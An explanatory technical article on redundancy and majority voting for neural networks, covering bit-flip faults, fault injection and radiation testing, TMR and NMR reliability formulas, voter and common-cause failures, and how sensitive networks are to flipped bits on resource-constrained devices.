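# Redundancy and majority voting for reliable neural networks, and what they cost on small devices

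## What can go wrong in a neural network, and which failures can extra copies correct?

Modular redundancy makes a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. Engineers run several copies of the same part on the same inputs and use the answer that most of the copies give. Aircraft flight controls and spacecraft have relied on this method for decades. Engineers now also apply it to neural networks, which do safety-related work in vehicles and satellites, often on small computers with little memory and power. Extra copies correct some of a network's wrong answers and have no effect on others, depending on what caused the error.

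### A network at work

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A training program adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the outputs are mostly right, after which the weights usually stay the same. Inference is the use of the trained network on new data. At each layer, a processor multiplies the incoming values by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The results, called activations, become the input of the next layer.

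*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that classifies traffic signs in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Two convolutional layers, with 16 and then 32 small filters, turn each image into 2,048 values. Two further layers reduce these to 128 values and then to 43 scores, one for each type of sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 photographs. The network outputs the type with the highest score. These layer sizes imply about 273,000 weights and 1.9 million multiply-add operations per image, which is tiny by current standards.

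All of these numbers occupy physical memory. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested a board on which an external memory chip holds the weights, inputs and activations in transit. An accelerator, a circuit specialised for multiply-add operations, fetches them and processes them in a 16-by-16 grid of arithmetic units with its own local memory. An ordinary processor running Linux starts each inference. The accelerator is built on a reconfigurable chip, so a further set of stored bits defines the circuit itself. A physical disturbance can corrupt bits in any of these places.

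### Faults, errors and failures

Johnson, in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or flaw in a hardware or software component. An error is incorrect information caused by a fault. A failure is wrong behaviour that reaches the user. When a neutron disturbs a memory cell, the disturbance is the fault, the changed bit in a stored weight is the error, and a stop sign reported as a speed limit is the failure. A corrupted weight that hardly matters for the current images may stay in memory for hours before it changes an answer.

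Here, a hardware fault means a physical defect or disturbance that makes a device store or compute a wrong value. A soft error is a wrong value that leaves the device undamaged. The simplest soft error is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1 or the reverse. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. Many small devices store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, in which 5 is 00000101. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 4. If the first bit flips, it becomes −123, because the first bit determines the sign.

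A single flip can be enough to change an answer. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, flipped one random bit in a random parameter of a network that read handwritten digits with 99.04 per cent accuracy, and the altered network read a 5 as a 7. Most flips do less, as later measurements show, and Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, sort the possible outcomes:

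- The fault is masked: it has no effect on the output.
- The program or the whole machine crashes, which at least makes the trouble visible.
- The program finishes and delivers a wrong output without any warning. This is silent data corruption. It is tolerable if the network's scores change but its decision stays the same, and critical if the decision changes.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault lasts only an instant, while a permanent fault stays until someone repairs or bypasses the part. Johnson adds the intermittent fault, which keeps reappearing. *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (Dave, Marchisio and colleagues, 2022) traces soft errors, which are transient, to neutrons from cosmic radiation and alpha particles from impurities in chip packaging. Permanent faults come from imperfect manufacturing and from aging,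 which slows transistors and wears away wires.

A transient fault can have a lasting effect because a soft error remains until the processor writes new data to the affected cell. Activations are overwritten with each image, so a flipped bit in an activation usually affects only one inference. Weights may not be rewritten while the device is on. In that case, a flipped bit in a weight affects every later inference, and further flips accumulate.

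Memon and colleagues recorded a case of persistent corruption while their board, exposed to a proton beam, was classifying images from a pool of ten. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although the pool contained no bird. The answers arrived at the normal rate, and the system log and power readings looked ordinary. So did a routine memory test, but it covered only 0.5 per cent of the memory. The wrong answers stopped when the accelerator was reloaded on schedule, so nobody knows how long they would have continued.

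*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a digit-reading network in a neutron beam. The network kept its accuracy of about 82 per cent in runs of about 20 minutes, but accuracy fell abruptly in two of six runs that lasted about four hours. A slow build-up of flipped weights would more likely cause a gradual decline, and the paper raises the possibility of faults outside the weight memory.

### Two ways to misread a traffic sign

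A network can also be wrong when its hardware works perfectly. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, used a classifier for the same 43 types of German sign. It was about 96 per cent accurate, so it misread roughly 500 of its 12,630 test images with no bits corrupted. These are model errors, meaning wrong answers from a network that is running exactly as designed. In Johnson's terms, their cause is a design flaw.

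If a particle flips the leading bit of an important weight in such a classifier, a car using it could misread a stop sign as a speed limit of 80. Reloading the correct weights fixes this error. The car could also misread the warning sign for a railway level crossing, which is not among the 43 types, because the classifier always reports whichever of those types scores highest, perhaps road works. Reloading doesn't help here, because the weights are already the ones that training produced.

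Now give the car three identical copies of the classifier, each with its own memory and processor, and let the majority decide.

| Situation | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no fault | stop | stop | stop | stop (right) |
| Stop sign, flipped weight in copy A | limit 80 | stop | stop | stop (right) |
| Level-crossing sign, no fault | road works | road works | road works | road works (wrong) |

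The vote removes the effect of the flipped weight because the particle struck only one of the three copies. It cannot correct the level crossing error, because identical copies given the same image produce the same 43 scores, however many copies there are. Their agreement is evidence that the hardware is working correctly, but not that the sign means road works. Johnson makes the same point about ordinary software, where a design mistake appears in every duplicate, so comparing duplicates does not reveal it. Different networks may disagree about an unfamiliar sign, which is the reason for voting among different versions.

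Identical copies also do not protect against a hardware fault that reaches all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a damaged camera sends the same corrupted image to all three copies, or a technician installs the same corrupted weight file three times, the copies will again agree on a wrong answer.

### Two copies, three copies and the voter

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) runs two copies and compares their results. If the copies disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. The system has to do something else, such as repeat the calculation, restart or hand control to a person.

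Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third copy and a majority vote. If one copy is faulty, the other two outvote it and the system continues without interruption. N-modular redundancy (NMR) generalizes this to N copies, usually an odd number. The majority is right as long as no more than (N − 1)/2 copies are faulty, so five copies tolerate two faults. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026) judge in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* that using more than three copies often brings little extra benefit for the added area and complexity. How much each copy improves reliability depends on how often single copies fail.

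The voter is the circuit or program that compares the results and chooses the output. If each of three copies produces a single bit, the voter outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. A broken voter can output the wrong result even when all three copies are correct. Designers can use three voters, one for each of three later components, but Johnson notes that most systems must eventually produce one result. An aircraft usually has a single actuator for each control surface, and a car must either brake or not.

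Voting is harder when healthy copies give slightly different numbers, as they can when each reads its own sensor. An exact comparison may then find no majority even though nothing is broken. One remedy is to take the middle of the three values. For a classifier, it is easier to vote on the final label, but this does not detect a copy whose scores are corrupt while its label is still correct. That copy stays in service, and if a second copy develops a fault, the correct copies may no longer form a majority. A TMR system must therefore detect and repair damaged copies as well as outvote them.

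Extra copies of a circuit are only one way to pay for redundancy. Johnson distinguishes four:

- Hardware redundancy spends chip area and power on additional circuits that work in parallel.
- Time redundancy repeats a calculation on the same circuit, which exposes transient faults but can repeat the effect of a permanent fault or a corrupted weight.
- Information redundancy stores extra bits with the data, as an error-correcting code (ECC) does, so that the device can detect or repair a limited number of flips.
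- Software redundancy includes additional checking code and, in its most ambitious form, several programs that separate teams have written for the same task.

Only the fourth, in the form of different designs, can correct a design mistake, and it works only to the extent that the designs make different mistakes.

### How researchers measure reliability

Natural faults are too rare to wait for, so researchers use fault injection, deliberately corrupting bits or signals, usually in software, to see how a system responds. The first of the two tools by Beyer and colleagues builds a second version of a network with a wrapper around each operation of a chosen type. The wrapper computes the normal result and then, with a probability set by the user, flips one random bit in it. The team ran each setting 100 times and compared the answers with the true labels or, when there were no labels, with a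 "golden run", the output of the same network without faults.

Fault injection is cheap and shows exactly where each fault began. Because it assumes a fault has occurred, it measures how often faults become failures, not how often faults happen. The result also depends on the kind of fault the experimenter chooses. *TreeFI* (2026), an injection method, follows the common practice of assuming one isolated bit flip at a time, but acknowledges that real faults may corrupt several bits together.

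A radiation-beam test exposes the actual device to a stream of particles. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran networks on graphics processors under about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with a natural rate at sea level of about 13 per square centimetre per hour. They kept errors below one in 1,000 executions so that two particles would rarely affect the same run. Dividing the number of failures by the number of particles per square centimetre gives a cross-section, the effective size of the target. Multiplying the cross-section by the particle rate where the device will be used gives an expected failure rate. Memon and colleagues counted seven interruptions of their software over 4.29 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre, giving a cross-section of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. They treat such figures as upper bounds because some interruptions may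 have had another cause.

Beam time is scarce, and because a radiation beam hits everything in its path, experimenters can see a wrong output but not where the fault began. All the interruptions and wrong outputs that Memon and colleagues recorded occurred under a wide beam that also covered the external memory chip. They could not attribute the failures to the memory, because the wide-beam runs also came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

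Beam tests and fault injection can give very different results. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that the object detector YOLOv3 misdetected objects 8.66 times as often in the beam as under injected single-bit flips. The gap nearly closed when they injected broader corruption, including wrong values across a whole group of 32 parallel threads. Claims of protection that rest only on single-bit injection therefore deserve some caution, especially for graphics processors.

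### What counts as a small device

A device is resource-constrained when one copy of the network already uses a large share of its memory, power or time.

The STM32N6 is a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, with an accelerator for neural networks. Its maker, STMicroelectronics, lists 4.2 MB of built-in working memory and publishes measurements for MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for mobile devices. The weights take up 4.13 MB in a separate flash memory chip, and the activations and buffers take up 2.01 MB of the working memory. One inference takes 23.2 milliseconds and draws an average of 257 milliwatts.

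The Jetson Orin Nano is a graphics module smaller than a credit card, for robots, cameras and similar machines. The larger of its two variants has 8 GB of memory and power modes of 7, 15 and 25 watts (NVIDIA, 2026). It can perform up to 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 33 trillion in its fastest mode, compared with 600 billion for the microcontroller's accelerator.

The task sets the deadline. If a camera delivers 30 images a second, either device has 33 milliseconds to process each one. On the STM32N6, one copy of MobileNet v2 uses about 70 per cent of that time and nearly half of the working memory, before the application does anything else.

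The overhead of DMR and TMR depends on the network as well as the device, so Dave and colleagues' conclusion that it is too high for resource-constrained uses of neural networks is too strong as a general rule. At one byte per weight, three sets of weights for the small traffic-sign network would take about 0.8 MB, which the STM32N6 could hold in its working memory. Three copies of MobileNet v2 running at once would need about 6 MB for their activations alone, which is more than the chip has.

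## How much reliability does a majority vote buy on paper?

Three copies of a network take three times the memory, so a designer needs to know how many failures the two extra copies prevent. Probability theory gives a precise answer if the copies fail independently and the voter rarely fails. The basic calculation dates from the early 1950s.

### Von Neumann's unreliable neurons

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether one could build a reliable machine from parts that often fail. The parts in his model are idealised neurons, which he said could equally be called electrical relays. Each has a few inputs and one output, all either on or off, and the output responds after a fixed delay. Each neuron gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε, independently of the others.

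Without protection, the errors build up. One of his examples is a memory loop that stores a signal by feeding its output back to its input. The probability that the loop still holds the right value falls towards one half over time. With ε = 0.005, it is about 68 per cent after 100 cycles.

In his first remedy, a majority organ, which is a voter for single bits, combines the outputs of three copies of the machine. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the voted output is wrong with probability

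ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong, and ε is the chance that the majority organ itself fails. If ε is below 1/6, repeated rounds of voting hold the error rate at a steady level, which is about 10 per cent for ε = 0.08. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate approaches 50 per cent despite the voting.

This scheme has two weaknesses. The final output comes from a single organ, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that organ. The number of parts also triples with every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps long would multiply the parts by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

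He therefore proposed multiplexing, which replaces each line with a bundle of N lines that all carry the same signal. A bundle counts as on if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on, and as off if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between is a malfunction. N components first perform each operation in parallel, which tends to increase the share of wrong lines. A restoring step then reduces that share by shuffling the lines and passing them in threes through majority organs. If the organs make no errors, this step cuts the share of wrong lines from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and a second pass cuts it to about 0.2 per cent.

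The shuffling is necessary because the calculation assumes that errors on the three lines entering an organ are independent. *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016) calls this random rewiring at every restoring step a major practical obstacle.

Von Neumann estimated how much redundancy a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need if each tube operated once every 5 microseconds. At an error rate of 0.005 per operation, the unprotected machine would make about a dozen errors in every 5-microsecond step. To run for 8 hours between errors, it would need to complete about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations without a mistake. That would require replacing each line with a bundle of about 14,000 lines, and using about 42,000 times as many components, because the restoring step needs two further rows. A bundle 25 per cent larger than this would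 be about 1,600 times as reliable. Von Neumann called the technique impractical for the technology of his day, but thought it might suit future components.

Later fault-tolerant computers needed only two copies of each part. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) attributed this partly to transistors being more reliable than von Neumann's components, but mainly to modular design. In von Neumann's model, a malfunction in any bundle brings down the whole machine. Gray's employer, Tandem Computers, built machines from modules that either worked properly or stopped, so that a spare could take over.

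Making a circuit reliable also makes it slower. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, presents Evans and Schulman's proof that a circuit of unreliable components needs more layers than a perfect one. For functions with many inputs, their bound implies at least 2 per cent more layers if three-input components give the wrong output 0.5 per cent of the time, and at least 68 per cent more if they do so 10 per cent of the time.

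### The formula for three copies and for N

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied majority voting to permanent faults. They had in mind space and military computers that nobody could repair during use. Let R be the probability that one copy works correctly for the whole mission. A TMR system with a perfect voter succeeds if all three copies work, which has probability R³. It also succeeds if exactly one copy fails, which can happen in three ways, each with probability R²(1 − R). The total is

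R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With N copies, the probability that exactly k of them fail is C(N, k) Rᴺ⁻ᵏ (1 − R)ᵏ, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. The reliability of NMR is the sum of these terms from k = 0 to (N − 1)/2. For five copies it is R⁵ + 5R⁴(1 − R) + 10R³(1 − R)².

Suppose one copy has R = 0.99, so it fails in one mission out of 100. A three-copy (TMR) system then fails with probability 0.0003, or about once in 3,400 missions, and a five-copy system with probability 0.00001, or about once in 100,000. The improvement is steep because each copy is unlikely to fail, and the TMR system fails only if at least two copies fail in the same mission, the five-copy system only if at least three do.

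Voting lowers reliability when each copy is more likely to fail than to work. If a single copy works with probability R, the gain from triplication is 3R² − 2R³ − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is negative when R is below 0.5. When one copy succeeds 40 per cent of the time, three copies succeed 35 per cent of the time and five copies 32 per cent. Malaiya (2020) compares this to democracy, where majority rule works only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

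The formula treats every case with two failed copies as a system failure. That is correct for a one-bit output, because two wrong copies must agree. Two faulty copies of a traffic-sign classifier might report different wrong labels. The voter would then find no majority and could raise an alarm. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) caution that copies from the same production process may share a defect and fail in the same way. The voter would then accept the wrong answer and flag the only healthy copy for repair.

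For identical networks, R covers only hardware faults, not model errors. Putting the traffic-sign classifier's 96 per cent accuracy into the formula would wrongly predict 99.5 per cent accuracy for three copies.

### Short missions, long missions and repair

R falls as a mission gets longer. If a copy fails at a constant rate λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and its mean life is 1/λ. TMR's reliability is then 3e^(−2λt) − 2e^(−3λt). The mean life of the system is the area under this curve, which is 3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ). Without repair, triplication therefore shortens the mean life by a sixth.

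Saltzer and Kaashoek explain this with an aeroplane that needs two of its three engines to fly. Each engine runs for an average of 6,000 hours before it fails. The first failure comes after an average of 2,000 hours and the second 3,000 hours later, so the plane's mean life is 5,000 hours, less than a single engine's. On a six-hour flight, however, the chance of failure drops from one in 1,000 with a single engine to three in a million. The advantage disappears at about 4,200 hours, when each engine's chance of still working has fallen to one half.

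The remaining pair fails as soon as either copy does. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a way to avoid this in spacecraft computers. After the first failure, the system also switches off one of the two good copies and continues with the other. Under the same assumptions, this raises the mean life to 4/3 that of a single copy, but it leaves no second copy to compare against to detect a later fault.

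Repair helps much more. If a failed copy returns to service after an average repair time that is short compared with its mean life, the mean life of the TMR system is roughly

(mean life of one copy)² / (6 × repair time)

For the aeroplane with an imaginary mechanic who replaces an engine in one hour, this comes to 6 million hours. Recovery from a transient fault can amount to automatic repair, because the affected copy works correctly again at the next operation. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe an arithmetic unit that runs at one billion cycles per second and makes an error every 10 seconds. Three such units, with a vote on every cycle, would go about 500 years between failures. If errors were 20 times as frequent, the system would fail 400 times as often, or about once a year.

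A flipped weight in a neural network stays wrong until the device reloads it, so the repair time depends on how often the device reloads its weights. If each copy's weights suffer a harmful flip once every 1,000 hours on average, three copies that never reload would give a correct majority for an average of 833 hours. If all three reload correct weights every hour, the vote would fail only when two copies suffer a harmful flip within the same hour, about once in 330,000 hours, or 38 years.

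### The voter's own failures

A single voter limits the reliability of the whole system. If it works with probability Rᵥ, the system succeeds with probability Rᵥ(3R² − 2R³). A voter that fails in one mission out of 10,000 keeps the system's failure rate above that level, however many copies feed it. Lyons and Vanderkulk used three voters so that a faulty one disables only the copy it feeds.

This arrangement also allows voting inside the machine. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has a 0.37 probability of running for as long as its mean life without failing. Triplicating the whole computer would reduce this probability to 0.31, since R is below one half. Dividing it into 60 equal modules and triplicating each one raises the probability to 0.95 if the voters are perfect, because each small module is very reliable over the same period.

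With perfect voters, smaller modules always improve reliability. If each voter works with probability 0.999, reliability peaks at 0.988 with 1,000 modules, then falls because additional voters cause more failures than they prevent. At the peak, each module is about as large as the voting circuitry that feeds it, and the computer is six times its original size. A reliability of 0.95 takes only 67 modules and 3.2 times the original size, so most of the benefit requires little more hardware than the three copies.

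The best place for a voter depends on the reliability of the parts around it. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed a triplicated timing circuit that sends pulses to many other modules. If all voters are alike, one set at the circuit's output is better than a set at every module's input, because fewer voters can fail. If the timing circuit is more reliable than a voter, it is better to have no voters there. A failed timing circuit then disables one copy of every module it drives, so a single timing circuit is better than three for missions longer than about a fifth of the mean life of the driven modules taken together.

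Real computers do not divide into equal modules, so Lyons and Vanderkulk also simulated a hypothetical one on an IBM 704. Their program made components fail at random, one after another, until the whole computer failed, and repeated this many times. In the original design, only some of the triplicated modules had voters after them. Replacing all the triplicated modules that lacked voters with single ones made the computer less reliable, but replacing only those found unsuitable for triplication in the timing-circuit analysis made it more reliable than the original.

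Spacecraft designers settled on fairly large modules. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, early studies triplicated individual logic gates, but as components improved, triplicating whole memories or arithmetic units became preferable because it used less voting circuitry. The logic of the Saturn V rocket's guidance computer had seven triplicated modules and was about 20 times as reliable over a 250-hour mission as a single copy, with about 3.5 times the components. The computer reported every disagreement to ground equipment before launch, because a rocket that took off with one copy already broken would have been less reliable than one with no redundancy.

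### When copies fail together

The formulas so far assume that copies fail independently. Engineers often correct for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each copy's failures comes from causes that disable all the copies at once. If R is again 0.99 and β is 5 per cent, a shared cause makes the system fail in 500 of every million missions, however many copies it has. Each copy also fails on its own with probability 0.0095, which goes into the binomial formula as before.

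The table gives expected system failures per million missions. The last column assumes independent copies and a single voter that fails in 100 of every million missions.

| Copies | Independent failures, perfect voter | 5% common-cause, perfect voter | Independent failures, imperfect voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | no voter |
| 3 | 298 | 769 | 398 |
| 5 | 10 | 508 | 110 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 500 | 100 |

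Going from three copies to five cuts the failure rate by a factor of 30 if failures are independent, but only by a third if 5 per cent of them have a common cause. Halving the common-cause share, β, would lower a three-copy system's failure rate almost as much, to 533 per million.

The 5 per cent is only an example, and the true share depends on the system. Flad and colleagues cite radiation tests of reconfigurable chips in which several bits flipped together in 21 per cent of upsets on an older generation and 59 per cent on a newer one with smaller features. Such a strike can hit two adjacent copies at once. In another study they cite, two-bit upsets corrupted triplicated circuits about 400 times as often as single flips did. Placing the copies further apart on the chip reduces this risk.

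Shared causes of failure can also lie outside the hardware. Gray studied seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems with duplicated hardware. The hardware had suffered an estimated 50,000 faults, but fewer than one in 1,000 of these interrupted service. Hardware caused 18 per cent of the system failures he analysed, administration and maintenance caused 42 per cent, and software caused 25 per cent. Duplicated hardware gives little protection against the last two.

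### Schemes with fewer modules

Each additional fault that NMR tolerates requires two more copies and a larger voter. *Majority and Minority Voted Redundancy for Safety-Critical Applications* (Balasubramanian, Maskell and Mastorakis, 2019) proposes a scheme that adds only one copy per additional fault. It puts three copies in a majority group and the rest in a minority group. It guarantees a correct output if at least two copies in the majority group and at least one in the minority group are correct. The analysis assumes perfect voters and equally reliable copies.

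For a small multiplier circuit, seven copies in this arrangement took 44 per cent less chip area and 43 per cent less power than nine copies under ordinary voting. Part of the saving comes from the voter. Judging by the published areas, ordinary voters took up two-thirds of the chip area in a nine-copy version of an even smaller circuit, a four-bit adder.

Five copies under ordinary voting survive any two faults. Five copies in the new arrangement are sure to survive two faults only if each group contains one of them, which is true of six of the ten possible pairs. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the two schemes as equally fault-tolerant, but this holds only for those six pairs.

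Their reliability formula for five copies simplifies to (3R² − 2R³)(1 − (1 − R)²), which is the TMR formula multiplied by a number below one, so by this measure the scheme is always less reliable than plain TMR, although it uses two more copies. At R = 0.99, it gives 398 failures per million, compared with 298 for three copies and 10 for five under ordinary majority voting. The formula somewhat understates the scheme's reliability, because the minority group can block a wrong 1 from the majority group as well as a correct 1.

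*System Reliability, Fault Tolerance and Design Metrics Tradeoffs* (2016), an earlier paper on the scheme, calls the loss of reliability moderate. At R = 0.9, six copies in the new arrangement have a reliability of 0.971, compared with 0.997 for seven copies under ordinary voting, so the six-copy arrangement fails more than ten times as often. Enlarging the majority group to five copies, with three more in the minority group, raises the reliability to 0.990, slightly below the 0.991 that ordinary voting achieves with five copies in total.

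## How much harm do hardware faults do to an unprotected network?

The formulas for majority voting start from the probability that a single copy fails. For a neural network, this probability depends on how often bits flip and how often a flip changes the answer. Most flips do not change the answer, so many people regard neural networks as naturally fault tolerant.

### The belief in natural fault tolerance

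*On the Reliability Assessment of Artificial Neural Networks Running on AI-Oriented MPSoCs* (Ruospo and Sanchez, 2021) gives two reasons why accuracy should decline gradually if a few neurons fail. A network spreads its work over many neurons, each of which computes one activation, and it usually has more neurons than its task requires.

Ruospo and Sanchez accept this reasoning for a network treated as pure mathematics, or for hardware in which every neuron has its own circuit. But a small device has far fewer arithmetic units than the network has neurons, so each unit computes many neurons in turn. A permanent defect in one unit can corrupt all of them. Some neurons also influence the output much more than others.

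A network that tolerates small, random noise may not tolerate bit flips. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) disturbed an image generator with ordinary noise and with bit flips of the same variance. The bit flips reduced image quality by 28 to 40 decibels more than the noise did, which means the mean squared error was roughly 600 to 10,000 times as large.

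### Why most flips have no effect

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add units that pass data to their neighbours. It multiplies 8-bit activations by 8-bit weights and adds up the products in 32-bit registers, which are small stores inside the processor. An error in one of these sums can disappear at several later points:

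- **Rounding:** The circuit drops the lowest bits of the sum to return to 8 bits, and any error confined to those bits usually goes with them. It also clips the result to between −128 and 127, which limits the size of larger errors.
- **Activation function:** A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a fault changes a sum from −20 to −90, the output is zero either way.
- **Pooling:** Max-pooling keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring values. An error in one of the others has no effect unless it makes that value the largest.
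- **Final choice:** Only the order of the top scores matters. If "stop" scores 90 and the runner-up 60, a fault that moves either score by 10 does not change the label.

Jonckers and colleagues flipped one random bit at a random moment in each simulated inference and compared the result with a fault-free run. The table shows how often a flip changed the label when it hit the most sensitive type of register.

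| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Labels changed, worst register |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | up to 30% |

Flips did the most harm in the 32-bit accumulator, which can hold very large errors and keeps a running sum for a long time. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed a label. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's good result on digits to greater redundancy, and its poor result on photographs to lower accuracy, which leaves a smaller gap between the top scores. Three networks are too few to separate these influences from the difficulty of the task, but they show that the same hardware can be ten times as vulnerable with one network as with another.

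### One flipped bit in two number formats

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128, so the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. When this weight is multiplied by an activation of 0.8, the product is far larger than any other term in the neuron's sum, and ReLU passes the result on to the next layer. If the weight had been −0.5, the sum would have been hugely negative and ReLU would have replaced it with zero. Many networks can tolerate one neuron wrongly outputting zero.

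Other flips in the same weight do much less harm. The second-highest exponent bit is 1, and changing it to 0 shrinks the weight to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, effectively removing one connection. A flip in the last fraction bit changes the weight by 0.00000006. The effect of a flip therefore depends on the original value as well as the bit's position. *TreeFI* shows this for the activations of a small image classifier, with 65,536 injected flips at each of two bit positions.

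Suppose the same weight is stored as a signed 8-bit integer in which each step represents 1/128. The value 0.5 is then 64, or 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −64, so the weight becomes −0.5. This is a change of 1, the largest that any single flip can cause. With an activation of 0.8, the weight's contribution changes from 0.4 to −0.4. This could change a close decision, but hundreds of other products in the sum may outweigh it.

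The worst flip is therefore much less harmful in the integer format, but the average flip may not be. A flip moves an eight-bit integer weight by about 32 steps on average, an eighth of the full range. In the floating-point format, 23 of the 32 bits are fraction bits, and flipping one changes the weight by at most half its value, usually by much less. For this reason, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe-NEureka* that protection methods that assume flips in fraction bits are harmless work less well for the integers common on small devices.

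### Which bits and layers matter most

Mubarik and colleagues at the chip maker AMD measured how errors in each bit position affected 16 networks, including image classifiers, language models and image generators. They mainly corrupted intermediate values. In the harshest test, they flipped the bit at the same position in every value of the targeted data.

Even then, quality stayed within the study's limits when the flips affected only the lowest bits. The most sensitive networks tolerated flips in the lowest 15 bits of a 32-bit number, the lowest 6 bits of a standard 16-bit number, and only the lowest 4 bits of bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a longer exponent and a shorter fraction. MobileNetV3-Large, a classifier designed for phones, tolerated flips in every fraction bit in all three formats, losing at most one percentage point of accuracy.

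Above the safe range of bit positions, the damage grows abruptly. In the language model Llama-3 8B, flipping bit 11 in 1 per cent of the 16-bit values raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.6 to 7.0. Flipping bit 12 raised it to 98.6. When two or three adjacent bits flipped together, the safe range shrank by at most one bit for each extra bit flipped.

The harm from a permanent fault depends on whether the bit sticks at 0 or at 1. An exponent bit stuck at 0 was usually harmless, since it can only make numbers smaller. The lowest exponent bit stuck at 1 raised perplexity by 5 per cent when it affected one value in 1,000, but 30-fold when it affected one value in 20.

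Sensitivity also varies between layers. When Mubarik and colleagues added the same relative amount of noise to one layer of Llama-3 8B at a time, perplexity rose 12.5-fold for the most robust layer and about 175,000-fold for the most sensitive. In BERT-base, a smaller language model, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the layer.

There is no simple rule for finding the sensitive layers. *Auto-Healer* (Suvizi and Venkataramani, 2025) describes late layers and fully connected layers as especially exposed, because late layers feed the output directly and fully connected layers combine information from everything before them. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) gives a partial counterexample. Its experiments used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt about 15 per cent of the bytes in a 4 MB section of VGG-11, an image classifier with 8-bit weights. Faults in the first or last section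 caused substantial damage, but faults in the middle barely affected accuracy, even though they altered roughly 600,000 weights. Those weights were only about 0.6 per cent of one huge fully connected layer. Such differences in sensitivity are the basis for copying only the critical parts of a network.

### Weights, intermediate values and control logic

Errors in intermediate values don't last as long as errors in weights, but a fault in the arithmetic circuits can spread within a single inference. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENFOR-SA* that one flipped register in a systolic array can corrupt several outputs, because the array passes the same number from unit to unit. Software that flips one bit in a finished layer output does not reproduce this effect. Their tool simulates the affected part of the array in detail and runs the rest of the network as ordinary software,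 which adds only 6 per cent to the running time on average.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a similar problem in graphics processors. Its simulations injected faults into individual logic gates and took more than three million simulator hours. Most of the bit-flip errors that reached the results changed more than one bit, and other faults produced zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. These findings help explain why beam tests can reveal more damage than software injection.

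Tedeschi and colleagues simulated 100,000 random faults in each of two layer types on NEureka, an unprotected accelerator. Between 6.5 and 7.6 per cent of the faults put a wrong result in memory. Fewer would have changed a final label, since the test covered single layers and counted any numerical difference. They then injected 100,000 bit flips into the controller alone, which controls which numbers the arithmetic units process and when. Most of the flips with a visible effect produced wrong results, and few caused the accelerator to hang. For example, a corrupted counter can reach its final value early, so the accelerator skips part of a calculation and carries on.

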